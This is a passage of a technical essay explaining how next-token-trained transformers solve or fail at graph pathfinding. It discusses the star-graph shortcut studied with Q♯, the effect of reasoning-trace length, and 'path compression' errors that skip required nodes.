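In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the graph stayed the same and the model had to memorise it. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) described a new graph in every prompt. Each was a *star graph*, which has $d$ branches of equal length that meet at a central node. The prompt lists the links and gives two nodes, with the centre as the start and the tip of one branch as the goal. The model has to write the path between them.

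A person can solve this by tracing the branch back from the goal. A model trained on next-token prediction learns an easier method. During training, the text includes the correct earlier nodes, so the model can predict nearly every node by looking up which link leaves the previous one. Only the first step out of the centre requires planning. The trained model picks that step at random and then follows the branch to its end, so on new graphs with $d$ branches it is right $1/d$ of the time, or 20% with five branches.

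Zhou and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean reliance on a misleading cue, not a shorter route, since all the branches are the same length. The data aren't skewed either, because no branch is systematically more common, and the 200,000 training graphs all come with correct paths. The model scores almost perfectly on those graphs. It fails because it can predict most of the training text by following links, without learning which branch leads to the goal.

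They then tried to repair the model with another 200,000 graphs, using three methods that change its weights directly. REINFORCE is a basic policy gradient method. DPO learns from pairs of good and bad answers, in this case a correct path and a wrong one written by the model, and RPO is a variant of DPO. REINFORCE and RPO stayed at $1/d$ or lower. DPO reduced the probability of the correct paths as well as the wrong ones and ended at 0% on some of the graphs. But two value-based methods, *controlled decoding* and the new Q♯, were almost perfect.

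Wang and colleagues' first theorem on policy gradient suggests why REINFORCE failed. Rewarding correct paths is nearly the same as fine-tuning on them, which is what taught the model to follow links in the first place. (It isn't exactly the same, because REINFORCE also gave wrong paths a reward of −0.1.) Zhou and colleagues likewise suggest that the cue is hard for a transformer to unlearn. Lack of exploration is an unlikely reason for the failure, since with two branches the model already wrote the correct path half the time.

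The value-based methods leave the original model unchanged and train a separate network to predict whether a partial path will end correctly. These predictions adjust the original model's probabilities. The new network can't make them just by checking that a path follows links, because wrong paths follow links too. The compared methods therefore differ in more than their objective, because the value-based ones add a network that never learned the shortcut. The comparison also isn't evidence for bootstrapping, because Q♯ learns from the final outcomes of whole paths.

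Models trained on next-token prediction don't always rely on a cue like this. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on about a million shortest paths in graphs with up to 10 nodes. The best model found a shortest path in 99.42% of tests on new graphs. Most of its errors were in graphs with many paths only slightly longer than the shortest. Every training path was optimal, so copying the data meant finding short routes, as in behavioural cloning from an expert.

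### A rare success behind a common failure

Zhou and colleagues also give an example that is much closer to a skewed dataset. The first choice leads either to a guaranteed reward of 0.1 or to a second fork. At that fork, the original model takes a branch worth 1 in 5% of cases and a branch worth 0 in the rest.

Controlled decoding scores each action by its average outcome under the original model. The second fork averages 0.05, so the method picks the certain 0.1, even though it could then choose the branch worth 1 at that fork. In the two-fork example, Monte Carlo values hid the short route in the same way.

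Q♯ averages an exponential of the outcome instead:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{R/\alpha}\mid s,a\big],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, $R$ is the final reward and $\alpha$ is the strength of the KL penalty. When $\alpha$ is small, the best outcomes dominate the average. At $\alpha=0.1$, the second fork has an effective value of $0.1\ln(0.05e^{10}+0.95)\approx0.70$, well above 0.1.

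Controlled decoding did as well as Q♯ on star graphs because the original model almost always follows a branch to its end once it has chosen one. The first step therefore almost determines the result, so averaging the outcomes is good enough.

The formula can also recover the rare route in the two-fork dataset. If we treat each trip's discounted return as its final reward, the routes have these weights:

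| Route | Weight | Share at $\alpha=0.1$ | Share at $\alpha=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.60\,e^{0.590/\alpha}$ | 56% | 6% |
| B, then the detour | $0.38\,e^{0.349/\alpha}$ | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| B, then the hop | $0.02\,e^{0.900/\alpha}$ | 41% | 94% |

With controlled decoding at $\alpha=0.05$, the policy would take B less than 1% of the time. Q♯ uses the same recorded outcomes, without bootstrapping or a max, and usually finds the short route because it averages the outcomes differently.

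This works because adding a token changes the text deterministically. In a random environment, the exponential would favour lucky actions, much as return-conditioned cloning does. The samples must also include the rare success. For tasks with only right and wrong answers, Zhou and colleagues' bound on Q♯'s errors includes the term $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the original model's chance of success. This term is 19 when $p$ is 5% and 999 when $p$ is 0.1%.

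Zhou and colleagues claim that, in their example, Q♯ also stays closer to the original model when the certain reward is the less likely choice at the first fork. Their calculation seems to count only that first choice. Always taking the 5% branch at the second fork adds another $\ln 20\approx3.0$ to the KL divergence, so the claim holds only when the certain reward is even less likely.

On real maths problems, controlled decoding and Q♯ were much closer in accuracy. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, a single answer to a grade-school problem was correct 69.1% of the time without guidance, 77.8% with controlled decoding and 78.4% with Q♯. The methods differed more clearly in KL divergence, which was 6.39 for controlled decoding and 2.65 for Q♯.

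### Longer working can lead to better answers

When a language model writes out its working before it answers, the length of its search matters as well as the length of the route. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025) varied only the length of the search in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*. Their graphs had up to seven layers of nodes with a weight on each link, and the model had to find the path from the first layer to the last with the lowest total weight.

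Every training text contained the graph, the working and an optimal answer. One kind of working used dynamic programming, completing each layer before starting the next, and took 33 steps on average. Another went as deep as possible along one path before backing up. It had to revise earlier results whenever it found a lower-weight path to a node, so it averaged 58 steps.

The model trained on the longer working gave more correct answers on new graphs, even when both models trained on the same amount of text and it therefore saw about a third fewer graphs. The gap was larger when both models saw the same number of graphs.

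Length alone wasn't the cause, since writing every step of the efficient working twice made it longer than the depth-first version but slightly reduced accuracy. Repeating steps at random reduced accuracy more. When the model trained on these random repeats always chose its most likely next token, it fell into loops, averaging 231 steps and finding the best path only 18% of the time. That rose to 81% with some randomness in its choices.

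Alberghi and colleagues attribute the advantage of depth-first working to its predictability. Each step usually extends the one before, so the next token is easier to guess, whereas the layer-by-layer method keeps jumping between paths. The models trained on depth-first working were more confident in their predictions, which fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't vary confidence separately from the search method.

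All the recorded answers are optimal, so this isn't a case of skewed data, missing coverage or a misleading cue. Its closest link to offline control is a third model, trained on intermediate steps that explored the graph in random order. The training examples averaged 43 steps, but when the model always chose its most likely next token, it averaged 62, close to the depth-first length. So choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always reproduce the typical length in the data.

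### Short routes that don't exist

A language model can also make a route too short by leaving out nodes the route has to pass through. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, call this *path compression*. They trained six-layer transformers on shortest paths through graphs of 1,000 nodes, divided into communities with many links inside them and few between them. The training data included 90% of all shortest paths. They counted an answer as correct if every link in it existed.

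Accuracy rose at first and then fell as training continued. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Communities | Link probability inside / between | 1 epoch | 7 epochs | 49 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 0.6 / 0.01 | 96.7% | 97.8% | 89.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.01 | 95.2% | 95.9% | 85.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 / 0.02 | 96.2% | 97.0% | 83.1% |

In the errors examined, the model most often jumped to a node three links away. It tended to skip nodes with few outgoing links, including the bridges between communities, and land on nodes with many. Adding layers didn't prevent the decline, which occurred in three different transformer designs.

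Dai and colleagues suggest that the model confuses nodes that often appear near each other with nodes that are directly linked. They describe its predictions as a mixture of one-step and two-step moves, with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$. A node two links away then beats a real neighbour on the way to it when

$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}>\frac{1}{\sum_m 1/\text{out}(m)},$$

where the sum covers every node $m$ that connects the start to the more distant node, and $\text{out}(m)$ is the number of links leaving $m$.

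For example, suppose the estate has roads to three lanes, and each lane leads only to the town square. With a weight of 0.7 on one-step moves and 0.3 on two-step moves, each lane gets a probability of 0.23 and the square gets 0.30. The model would be right 70% of the time if it sampled its next step, but its most likely choice would be the square, which has no direct road from the estate. The mixture is an assumption, and it doesn't explain why the two-step weight would grow late in training.

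Missing coverage is unlikely to be the main cause, since the training data held nearly all the paths. Frequency matters because errors cluster around nodes that appear often, but the model isn't choosing a common route over a rare one. If Dai and colleagues are right, it takes two nodes often appearing together as a sign that they're linked, which isn't always true.

This mistake resembles that of an offline Q-learner that drives into the unexplored alley, but it comes from prediction alone rather than from taking a max over uncertain values. It also makes success harder to measure, because a written path with a missing step can look like an improvement unless someone checks each link, whereas a robot that tries to drive through a wall fails to arrive.

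The same problem appeared when paths were written as ordinary sentences. Dai and colleagues turned paths through a network of 500 people into short stories about their relationships and trained new models on them. The models preserved the order of the relationships best early in training, then began to skip people even though their prediction loss was already low.

They tested whether further training could reverse the damage in models whose accuracy had fallen from 85% to 75% and then 68%. PPO, a widely used policy gradient method, raised accuracy by up to about 30 percentage points, compared with about 20 for supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was also unstable on the most damaged model and sometimes made it worse. PPO rewarded the model for using links that exist, which directly discouraged invented ones, whereas fine-tuning only supplied more examples of correct paths.

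Policy gradient helped here but not on star graphs, possibly because these models had already memorised most of the links in a single graph, so the reward only had to make them use those links again. On a star graph, a model that follows links has never learned to trace a branch back from the goal, and a reward for the whole path doesn't teach it to do so.
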